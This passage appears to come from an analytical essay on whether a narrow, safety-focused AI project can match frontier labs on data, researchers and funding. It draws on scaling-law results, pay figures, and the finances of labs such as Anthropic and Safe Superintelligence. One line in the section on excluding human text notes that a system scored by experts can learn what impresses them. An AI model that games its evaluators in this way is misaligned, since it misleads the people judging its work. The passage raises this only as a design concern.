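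Even the lowest of these figures is far more than the roughly $47,000 that one AlphaFold training run costs with efficient software. DeepMind would not have needed every structure, but a tenth of the 2023 archive would still have cost about $2 billion. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a narrow system can be cheap once the public has paid for the data, but a founder can infer very little from it about fields where that has not happened.

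Running the archive costs far less than filling it. In 2023 the American centre spent about $7.5 million in federal money on taking in, storing and distributing structures. The archive grew mainly because laboratories were already determining structures with other grants and journals required them to share the results. A narrow project that wanted a similar archive of, say, antibody measurements could pay for the database but couldn't require laboratories to contribute their data.

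Google or OpenAI can download the same structures from a public archive as a nonprofit can, so the archive removes one obstacle for a narrow project without giving it an advantage.

### How much specialised data general training can replace

When a field lacks data, a broadly trained model needs less of it. Hernandez and colleagues measured how much less. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models saw only Python, while others first learned from ordinary text and then trained on a small amount of Python. For each model in the second group, they asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. When specialised data are scarce, the answer follows a simple formula:

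D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the amount of Python, in characters, that the text replaced. D_F is the amount of Python the model trained on, and N is its number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The constants come from the experiments, which gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38 for training on text and then Python.

Suppose a model has 100 million parameters and the team has 1 million characters of Python. The formula gives

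D_T = 19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38 ≈ 250 million

The text helps as much as about 250 million extra characters of Python would, so each character of Python counts for about 250. The table shows how this changes with more Python or a larger model.

| Python available (characters) | Model parameters | Python that the text replaces (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 million | 250 million |
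| 10 million | 100 million | 380 million |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 600 million |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 910 million |

Ten times as much Python increases by about half the amount of data that pretraining replaces, whereas a model ten times as large more than doubles it. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, making the model ten times larger is worth about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. This favours frontier labs, because they can afford the larger model, while the small dataset may be all that anyone has.

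The content of the broad data also matters. When half of the earlier training data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example above, this raises the amount of data replaced from 250 million characters to about 870 million. A narrow project may therefore benefit from looking for data from neighbouring fields before paying for more from its own.

Transfer can also hurt performance. When Hernandez and colleagues trained small models on a very large amount of Python, those pretrained on text did worse than those trained only on Python, perhaps because the earlier training had made them less able to adapt. A team with plenty of specialised data may therefore do better to train from scratch.

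The constants apply only to Python, so a team in another field would have to fit its own. The paper suggests fine-tuning an existing model on 1 percent and then 10 percent of the available data to see how fast the error falls. A founder could run this test before deciding whether to spend $10 million on more measurements.

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI looked at what general training cannot replace. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a language model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 points in its general training and fine-tuned it on small samples from five datasets. The results fitted

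L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of general training, f is the number of specialised examples, and E is again the floor. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, remains.

G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopaedia of invented people in an invented world. With unlimited general training and 1,000 examples, the formula puts the error at about 0.11 above its floor for the mathematics papers and 1.10 above it for the encyclopaedia. Halving that 1.10 would take about 280 times as many examples. This makes sense, because a model can't learn where an invented person was born by reading about the real world. Unpublished laboratory results are in some ways like the encyclopaedia, but physics and chemistry constrain them, and a general model may know something about both.

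A small gap can be misleading. Barnett found a gap of only 0.55 for a house cat's genome, probably because the genome contained little that the model could learn.

None of this shows whether ever larger general models will eventually make specialised ones pointless. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviewed the research on scaling and found no controlled study that scaled up both a language-based model and a specialised design while measuring the gap between them.

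### How often scarce data can be reused

A team with a small dataset can train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what the repeats are worth. Their formula is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh data that would have been equally useful. R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and was about 15 in the experiments.

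| Passes through the data | Worth, in multiples of the original data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training on the same data four times works almost as well as training on four times as much data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained four times on 44 billion tokens, had an error only 0.5 percent higher than a model trained on 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 passes, further repeats add little. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of molecules, with limited improvement after several passes through the same collection.

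Newer work suggests that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula overstates how much large models gain from repeated data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In many of the heavily repeated runs, the model ended up worse than if it had stopped after one pass, which the formula implies cannot happen.

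Chai and Xiong predict that a team with 500 million tokens would get the lowest error by training a 164-million-parameter model for 5.3 passes over them. Using C ≈ 6ND, that run takes about 2.6 × 10^18 operations, which cost about $7 at the prices used earlier. Within the range they tested, any further compute makes the model worse. A frontier lab with only those tokens and the same method would therefore do no better than a team that could afford only the $7 run.

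A frontier lab could also use other methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to get the most from fixed data when compute is not a constraint, because they expect the supply of web text to grow by about 3 percent a year while pretraining compute quadruples annually. They made two main changes to the usual method. They raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising, to up to 30 times the normal strength. They also used an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

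Kim and colleagues estimate that, with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, the combination does as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times the data. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained the usual way on 73 billion.

Extra compute can therefore make up for some missing data, and at this scale a narrow project can afford it as easily as OpenAI can. Training eight models with 300 million parameters, each for 16 passes through 200 million tokens, would use about $115 of chip time, although finding good settings takes many more runs. The labs' larger advantage when data are scarce is what their models have already learned from other data.

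A project that trains its own model can also choose when to introduce its data. Teams usually save specialised data for fine-tuning at the end. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, instead mixed a small collection into general training from the start, as up to 5 percent of the total, and then also fine-tuned on it. Each collection had about 300 million tokens, and general training used 200 billion.

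On mathematical proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters trained in this way did better than a conventionally trained one with 3 billion. The smaller model closed 81 percent of the gap to the larger one on music notation but only 23 percent on chemistry, probably because ordinary web text already contains a fair amount of chemistry. The general data around the specialised examples seem to stop the model from memorising them, so training can repeat them 30 times or more without much harm. The smaller model's general training would cost about $3,000 at the prices used earlier. Doing the same with a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would cost millions, and a team that starts from somebody else's finished model can't do it.

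### The cost of leaving people out

Hubinger's STEM AI would be trained on as little information about people as possible, so its developers would have to exclude most general text. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, when only 1 million characters of Python were available, training on ordinary text helped as much as 250 million characters of Python would have. A team that excluded ordinary text for safety reasons would have to find most of those 250 million characters elsewhere.

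The scaling law for text gives a rough estimate of how much filtering would hurt a model's overall performance. Suppose a general collection has 10 trillion tokens and a strict filter keeps 2 percent of them, or 200 billion. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the part of the error that comes from limited data becomes 4.2 times as large. Sixteen passes through the remaining text would reduce that to about 1.8 times, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that this might be too many passes for a large model. The 2 percent is a guess, and the actual share would depend on how strict the filter is.

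Strict filtering is itself a problem, because almost everything people write contains information about people. In scientific papers, researchers argue with rivals, thank colleagues and try to persuade readers. Even Python code contains English comments and function names that explain its purpose to other programmers. A filter that removes all of this also removes some of the most useful explanations, while a looser one weakens the safety argument. Expert feedback raises a similar problem, because when experts score a system's answers, the system can learn what impresses them.

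How much a project loses by training without human text depends heavily on the task. AlphaFold learned from protein structures, which contain no information about what people believe or want, and it used no human text. A system that practises Go against itself or looks for proofs that a computer can check doesn't need human text either, so excluding it loses very little on tasks like these. The loss would be greatest for a system that has to plan experiments or work out why one failed, because most of what people know about that is in papers, textbooks and conversations.

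A founder who wants this kind of safety should therefore choose a task that has plenty of measurements or can be scored automatically. If the project chooses the task first and filters the data afterwards, it could end up with a system that lacks knowledge of people but is also poor at science.

### What the labs have and what a project might get

Frontier labs get data from their products. When a programmer asks a model to fix some software, runs the result and comes back with an error message, the lab can learn both what people need and whether the answer worked. Labs whose models have many users gather this experience faster, as in Drexler's point about self-driving cars. But these records cover only what customers already do, and few users are measuring how well antibodies bind to a virus. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not by default train on what their business customers send.

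The labs also buy data. They pay specialists to write difficult problems with reliable ways to score the answers. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task while a program marks its attempts. *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (TechCrunch, 2025) cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year.

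As with compute, the relevant comparison is spending on the project's own task. If a lab spent 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million, on that task, a project with $30 million could outspend it, though the lab would also gain whatever carried over from its other environments. That gain could be large in software, where debugging one program is much like debugging another, but would probably be smaller in a field where progress depends on measurements nobody has taken.

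A narrow project may get data that the labs can't, because the holders of the data trust it more. Hospitals hold patient records, software companies know about flaws they have not yet fixed, and government laboratories have results on dangerous viruses. Some may prefer to share these with a nonprofit that has promised to build one limited system and has no chatbot to improve. The project could also train its model on a hospital's own computers, so that the records never leave the hospital.

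The owners will want evidence of good security, not just a good purpose, before they trust the project with their data, and a large company may have more of that evidence than a new nonprofit. Each agreement can take months of legal work, and the owners can later share the same data with a frontier lab. Data on viruses or software flaws would also be dangerous if stolen, so the project would have to spend part of its budget protecting that data.

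A project can also build one dataset with unusual care. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds data quality to the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q measures data quality, and γ sets how much it matters. Multiplying the quality by c has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by c^(γ/β). If γ and β were equal, doubling the quality of the data would help as much as doubling the quantity. The paper reports tests of the formula on training data that was deliberately corrupted to different degrees.

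For laboratory data, quality can mean that every group measures the same thing in the same way and records its failures as well as its successes. Published results often fall short on both counts because laboratories use different methods and journals prefer experiments that worked. A team with $30 million could pay several laboratories to test 10,000 candidate antibodies by one agreed method, at $3,000 each. It could choose each batch based on where its model was most uncertain, and hold back some results to test the model. A frontier lab could easily afford the same work, but it would need a reason to put that much effort into one family of viruses.

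## Hiring and keeping researchers

People who can design a good set of measurements, or train a model on the results, have well-paid alternatives. A small project competes for them with frontier labs on pay, on compute per researcher, and on colleagues, since good researchers want to work with people they can learn from. It will usually pay less. It may compete better on compute than its budget suggests if its task needs little compute or its team is small.

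### What frontier labs pay

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts this at $106,920 a month per employee, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This average covers the whole company, including sales and office staff, and much of the pay is presumably stock.

Junior researchers earn less, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Adjusted for prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Yet DeepSeek produced one of the first good reasoning models, so a lab can do important work without paying the highest salaries. However, DeepSeek's researchers may find it harder to take a job in San Francisco.

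At the top of the pay range, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, add that technology companies spend billions on hiring away start-ups' leading staff without buying the start-ups. A nonprofit's legal structure can stop a takeover, but it can't stop competitors from hiring its staff.

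Stock makes the gap much larger. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. At that price, its 5,300 employees held stock worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Early hires pull that average up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million.

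Governments and universities pay far less than frontier labs. The main US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Postdoctoral researchers at American universities typically earn $60,000 to $80,000. American safety nonprofits often offer roughly $100,000 to $300,000 for technical work. The better-paying nonprofits come close to junior salaries at frontier labs, but they cannot offer stock.

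A narrow project also needs people whom the frontier labs try much less hard to hire. The hypothetical antiviral project might need forty virologists, chemists and laboratory technicians, plus ten people who can train large models, who are the only ones likely to have an offer from OpenAI.

### What a team of 50 costs

Suppose the Canadian nonprofit with C$300 million (about US$216 million) must pay for both staff and compute from that money. A staff of 50 is plausible, given that the 2021 AlphaFold paper had 34 authors. An average nonprofit salary of $190,000, plus about 30 percent for taxes, benefits and an office, comes to roughly $250,000 a person. The table uses Anthropic's average of $1.28 million for frontier pay.

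| Team | Cost per year | Share of the grant per year | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 at nonprofit pay | $12.5 million | 6% | 23% |
| 45 at nonprofit pay, 5 at frontier pay | $17.7 million | 8% | 33% |
| All 50 at frontier pay | $64 million | 30% | 119% |

Paying the entire team at frontier rates would use up the grant in under three and a half years, even if the project rented no chips. The project could afford to pay five people at that rate, but the other 45 may resent it. Frontier pay also won't attract researchers to whom Meta would offer $250 million.

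### How too little compute leads to too few people

Researchers learn by running experiments, so they care how much compute they will have. After paying nonprofit salaries for four years, the team of 50 would have $166 million left for compute, or about $830,000 per person per year. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $7.4 million a year per employee. If 60 percent of that goes to R&D, as the 2025 estimates imply, the figure is about $4.5 million. It would be higher per researcher, because many employees do no research.

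Suppose trying out a new idea costs $20,000 and one trial in 40 leads to a useful improvement. A researcher with $830,000 a year finds about one improvement, while the same researcher with $4.5 million finds five or six and has a much better record to show the next employer. The people with the most offers leave first. Those who stay have fewer good colleagues, which gives the next candidate another reason to say no, so a project that began with too little compute ends up with too few good researchers as well.

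Researchers sometimes move to a lab with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But as Epoch AI points out, they also move to labs with more compute, especially from universities to companies. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason.

A small project has some protection against this. At nonprofit pay, a team of 20 would leave nearly $2.5 million of compute per person per year, about three times the $830,000 that a team of 50 would leave. Choosing a cheap task helps even more. A training run of the protein-design system Emyx costs about $1,500, so even $830,000 would pay for some 550 runs a year. That is probably more than one person could interpret, so a researcher on such a project would gain little from a frontier lab's chips.

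Safe Superintelligence is working on general AI, so it could not avoid the need for large amounts of compute by choosing a less demanding task. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company reached a deal with Nvidia in July 2026 that would increase its compute about tenfold, and that Sutskever said it now had research worth scaling up.

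The same reasoning applies to colleagues. If a lab with 5,300 employees put 2 percent of them on antivirals, it would have 106 people on the subject, about twice as many as a 50-person project. A narrow project might assemble one of the best groups in its own field, even though it can't attract the best AI researchers in general.

### A survey of AI researchers

Many AI researchers rate talent above compute. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in the United States about their most significant project of the previous five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data.

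For a survey, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University drew up a list of about 27,000 authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences and 3,900 people with AI jobs in industry. They ran the survey between late spring and July 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, together less than 2 percent of the list. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics.

The 90 and 52 percent figures are less informative than they look, because respondents rated each factor separately and probably every significant research project needs skill. Gelles and colleagues came closer to the choice a founder faces when they asked what respondents would buy first if their project's budget doubled. Fifty-two percent said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute.

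The survey was a weak description of frontier work even in 2022. The respondents who used the most compute worried the most about not having enough. They were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of it and to call compute an important factor in leaving academia, which fits the idea that too little compute drives people away. Gelles and colleagues wrote that compute was holding back work on large general models, but only for a small minority of researchers. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and that minority now includes the staff of the frontier labs.

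Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress over the previous decade, while 40 percent strongly agreed that it would drive progress over the next. So far, though, the labs have continued to spend heavily on compute.

The survey probably applies better to a narrow project than to OpenAI, because most respondents were working on particular problems with fairly ordinary resources. One wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher might be happy designing proteins on a nonprofit's budget, but perhaps not training a genome model as large as Evo 2.

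### Whether a mission makes up for lower pay

Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. Many of these people could have earned more doing something else, so the growth suggests that a mission attracts staff. But the total includes safety teams at frontier labs, which pay well, and is only about a fifth of Anthropic's headcount. A 50-person project that hired only technical safety researchers would need about one in twelve of them.

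Anthropic is good evidence that a mission helps with hiring. In 2025 it was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it lost them, compared with 2.18 times at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to data from the investment firm SignalFire reported by OODA Loop. A fast-growing company will have a high ratio whatever its staff believe, but Fortune (2025) writes that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers, and that employees also value its autonomy and open debate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's largest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

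This hurts a narrow project in one way, because someone who cares about safety can work on it at Anthropic with frontier pay and compute. Evan Hubinger, who described STEM AI in 2020, now leads alignment science there. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other important staff who stayed also endorsed the warning in public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People can evidently believe that the labs are dangerous and still think that a lab is the best place for them to work.

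Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up equity that would have started vesting two months later. Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, which may have made the decision easier. Mills adds that others who had resigned over safety left after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested.

Researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In the autumn David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Such resignations help a narrow project only if the people leaving want to build something narrow, and many would rather campaign or join another lab. Several former OpenAI staff had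 gone to Anthropic by July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

Daniel Gross's departure from Safe Superintelligence suggests that a mission and a lot of money may not be enough to keep people. Gross co-founded the company and was its chief executive, but left in 2025 to join Meta's new Superintelligence Labs.

One departure is weak evidence, and Gross was better known as an investor than as a researcher. The company also survived, and a year later Nvidia invested in it after seeing its unpublished research. High pay doesn't always keep people either. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. But Meta can replace almost anyone, whereas a 50-person project may depend on three or four people, and losing even one of them to a rival would seriously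 damage it.

One advantage of low pay is that it discourages people who mainly want to get rich. Fore writes in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission, and that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. A nonprofit doesn't need to screen candidates this way because it has no stock to offer them.

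### Anthropic staff who can now afford to leave

Anthropic's IPO gave thousands of experienced people enough money to accept a much lower salary. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. At the offer price, someone with $10 million of stock could sell $4.5 million. Before tax, that would cover the difference between a $190,000 nonprofit salary and a $350,000 lab salary for 28 years.

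A narrow project would need very few of the 2,800 employees with more than $10 million. If one in 50 joined, it would have 56 experienced staff.

Anthropic's employees have reasons to stay, though. Much of their stock remains unsold, and some of it may not have vested. Wealth also makes pay less important to them, so compute and colleagues matter more, and Anthropic is strong on both. Others may stop working altogether. Kanchwala's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* summarises a New York Times report that many plan to buy family homes and support relatives, and that some are considering donations worth millions. On the day of the flotation, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked whether staff would leave in large numbers, and two weeks later it was still too early to tell.

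The IPO may also make it easier to hire people who have never worked at Anthropic. Its staff held options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to Cameron, and those shares sold for $83, more than 28 times as much. For a new employee's stock to do equally well, Anthropic would have to grow from about $1.5 trillion, its value at the offer price, to more than $40 trillion. People who choose a nonprofit over Anthropic today are therefore probably giving up much less than those who did so in the company's early years.

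### AI agents in place of staff

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run experiments with little supervision, could let a project manage with fewer people. The saving depends on how much of the work they can do. If agents make a fraction p of the work s times faster, the team as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose agents make 80 percent of a software security team's work ten times faster. The team then works about 3.6 times as fast, so 14 people can do what 50 did before. On an antiviral project with a lot of laboratory work, agents might speed up only 40 percent of the work by the same factor. That team would work about 1.6 times as fast and need 32 people instead of 50, and it would still need 30 if the agents were infinitely fast.

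The compute that agents run on also costs money. At nonprofit pay, replacing a team of 50 with 14 people and their agents saves money only if the agents cost less than about $640,000 a year for each of the 14. At Anthropic's average pay, the limit is about $3.3 million, so a lab with expensive staff has reason to spend about five times as much per person on agents as a nonprofit.

If agents let the security team test ideas 3.6 times as fast, the team also needs 3.6 times the compute for those tests, unless the agents help it choose better experiments. On a compute-heavy task, the team can then run short of compute instead of people.

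In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI agents were speeding up the labs' own research, perhaps noticeably, but that the effect was not "game-changing". It expected the effect to become game-changing within a few years, and expected the labs to pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Agents speed up rivals too, so they help a project more if its requirement is fixed than if it rises as rivals improve.

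Some of the work is hard to hand over to AI agents. People still have to persuade a hospital to share its records and judge whether the finished system is safe to use. They also have to check what the agents produce. If 14 people oversee as much code as 50 used to write, each has to review about three and a half times as much as one person used to write, and in a safety-motivated project that review has to be thorough.

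## Paying for a project without a broad product

A narrow project needs funding for staff, chips and laboratory tests until it has something to sell, which may never happen. Frontier labs raise this money more easily than specialised developers, largely because they can sell one general model in many markets.

### One model, many markets

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition among AI companies, divides the cost of a general model into three parts: a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each new use, and a low running cost for each answer. This cost structure creates economies of scale, because the average cost falls as customers increase. It also creates economies of scope, meaning that one company can serve several markets more cheaply than separate companies could.

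Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on a general model and another $20 million to adapt it to each of 200 markets. Customers in each market pay $50 million more than it costs to run the model for them. The lab's profit, in millions of dollars, is

200 × (50 − 20) − 2,000 = 4,000

A company that trains the same general model but serves only one market gets

50 − 20 − 2,000 = −1,970

The second company needs a much cheaper system, and how much cheaper depends on what the lab does. If the lab stays out of the market, the company can spend up to $50 million without losing money. To match the lab's average cost, it can spend at most $30 million, which is the lab's $20 million for adaptation plus a $10 million share of the general model. But the lab has already paid for the general model, so it gains from entering at any price that covers the $20 million. Once it has spent the $20 million too, it gains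 from any price above its running costs.

By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. A specialised company can't survive that competition by being slightly cheaper, so its system has to do something customers can't get from a general model.

A narrow system can still be profitable if it costs little to build or serves a very valuable market:

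| Narrow system | Customers pay, above running costs | Cost to build | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, in an ordinary market | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Expensive, in an ordinary market | $50 million | $750 million | −$700 million |
| Expensive, in a very valuable market | $3 billion | $750 million | $2.25 billion |

The last row looks attractive, but investors also have to consider delay and the chance of failure. If a project costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns its revenue after T years, and investors want a return of r a year, the market has to be worth at least

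v = c × (1 + r)^T ÷ p

A $750 million antiviral project with a 30 percent chance of success, a five-year wait and a required return of 15 percent a year must bring in about $5 billion if it succeeds. A $3 billion market isn't enough, even though it is four times the project's cost.

The lab can fail too, but it spreads its risk across 200 markets. If it has an independent one-in-five chance of failing in each, it will nearly always succeed in at least 145 and make more than $1 billion. Investors could get similar protection by buying shares in 200 specialised companies, so this is a smaller advantage than it seems. But each of those companies would have to pay for its own pretraining, while the lab pays for it only once.

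Sharing a general model across markets saves the lab little when most of the cost is specific to one market. If an antiviral system needs $400 million of new laboratory measurements, the lab and the narrow project both have to buy them, and the lab's general model saves it perhaps a few million dollars in training. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, gives the example of a hospital that adapts a general model with its own treatment records. An AI company wanting to provide healthcare itself would first have to acquire such data. A narrow project is therefore least disadvantaged by economies of scope in fields where specialised data are the main expense.

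### Why investors accept losses from general labs

The 200 markets in the example leave $6 billion after adaptation, enough to support three labs with fixed costs of $2 billion each. If the fixed cost per lab triples each year while the amount left over doubles, the market can support two labs after one year and only one after two years. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs push the industry towards monopoly in this way, though in 2024 they were unsure whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

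Investors may accept years of losses if they expect to own a company that outlasts its competitors. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, many of which lost money until a few companies became dominant and began to earn monopoly profits. A company that makes antivirals can offer investors a profitable drug, but not a share of the revenue from almost every other industry.

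General ambitions don't guarantee enough money either. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a general AI start-up, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suggest that all three start-ups had realised how fast the necessary investment was growing.

### A benefit that no customer pays for

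Part of what a safety-motivated project produces also has no buyer. Suppose the antiviral team spends an extra $50 million to ensure that nobody can use its system to design a more dangerous virus. A hospital that buys the drug gets the same drug either way. Most of the people the precaution protects aren't customers, and a rival that skips it can charge less. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may lead AI companies to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. They think a more concentrated market might handle these risks better, although it would bring the usual harms of monopoly.

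Governments can pay for things that customers won't, but each government gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the $750 million project would reduce the expected worldwide damage from pandemics by $5 billion, and that countries benefit in proportion to the size of their economies. Canada would gain about $100 million and Germany about $200 million, so even together they would have no financial reason to pay the whole bill. The United States would gain about $1.25 billion, so it would still benefit financially from paying alone, but it might prefer to wait for someone else to pay.

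This problem is hardest to solve for safety work without commercial value, but some safety work can be sold. A bank, for example, will pay to have flaws in its software found before thieves find them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) in the business because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

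Donors may not have to pay for everything, though. In the antiviral example, investors could justify spending about $450 million for a 30 percent chance at a $3 billion market. A donor who gave the other $300 million could make the project possible. The investors would then own much of it, and they would want it to make drugs that sell.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, with the stated aim of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later said that donors gave the nonprofit about $130 million in total. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for the growing cost of compute. Microsoft became the main investor and, according to Korinek and Vipra, had provided close to $14 billion by November 2024, roughly a hundred times what the donors gave.

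OpenAI at first capped what investors could earn. The cap on Microsoft's initial $1 billion was reportedly 100 times the investment, so Microsoft could receive up to $100 billion before further profit on that stake went to the nonprofit. In October 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It then committed to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, in which the nonprofit would hold only a minority stake.

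Suppliers also had reason to invest. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in the company in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia would gain a stake in OpenAI and a very large customer.

OpenAI's history is good evidence that $130 million in donations can't pay for a race to build general AI. OpenAI sought investors because that goal kept getting more expensive. But its history doesn't prove that a nonprofit can't pay for serious AI work, as people often assume. The same $130 million would have covered the $32 million of staff time estimated earlier for AlphaFold about four times over.

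Former OpenAI employees who disagreed with that company's increasingly commercial direction founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Five years later it also depends on a broad product. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute and staff together. Its stock market listing in November then raised $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That is a record, but it would cover only about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate.

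Anthropic's founders knew that commercial pressure could be dangerous. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that the main ways of holding a company to account under corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no direct stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. This gives directors more freedom to refuse a profitable but dangerous plan. But they still have to find nearly $40 billion a year for compute, and only customers and investors have offered that much.

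### Safe Superintelligence and its investors

Safe Superintelligence seems to show that investors will fund a safety-focused company that has no product. Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started it in June 2024 and said that revenue targets and commercial products would not distract them. By July 2026 it had still not released a model. It had raised more than $7 billion by then, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to PitchBook data reported by SiliconANGLE. Earlier reports had put the amount raised at $3 billion.

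The July 2026 deal, meant to increase the company's compute tenfold, combined an investment from Nvidia with access to its newest chips, the Vera Rubin platform (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither company published the sum, but Bloomberg put it at several billion dollars. In return, Nvidia also gets help designing its current and future computing platforms, and the endorsement of a well-known researcher who calls those chips his "big bet".

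This is weak evidence for a narrow project, because the investors hope to own part of a general superintelligence. If an investor thinks the company has a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $5 trillion, that chance is worth $50 billion before discounting for the wait, which is more than the $32 billion valuation. A company whose only product is an antiviral in a $3 billion market could not justify that valuation even if it were certain to succeed. Few founders of a narrow project would have Sutskever's reputation either.

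Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, has similar backing but doesn't present itself mainly as a safety project. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the lab agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. It will use them to train its own models and run products that users can adapt. If Nvidia makes large deals with OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, the common factor is probably demand for general AI and for Nvidia's chips. Safety may have helped Safe Superintelligence attract some of its investors, but there is no need to assume it did.

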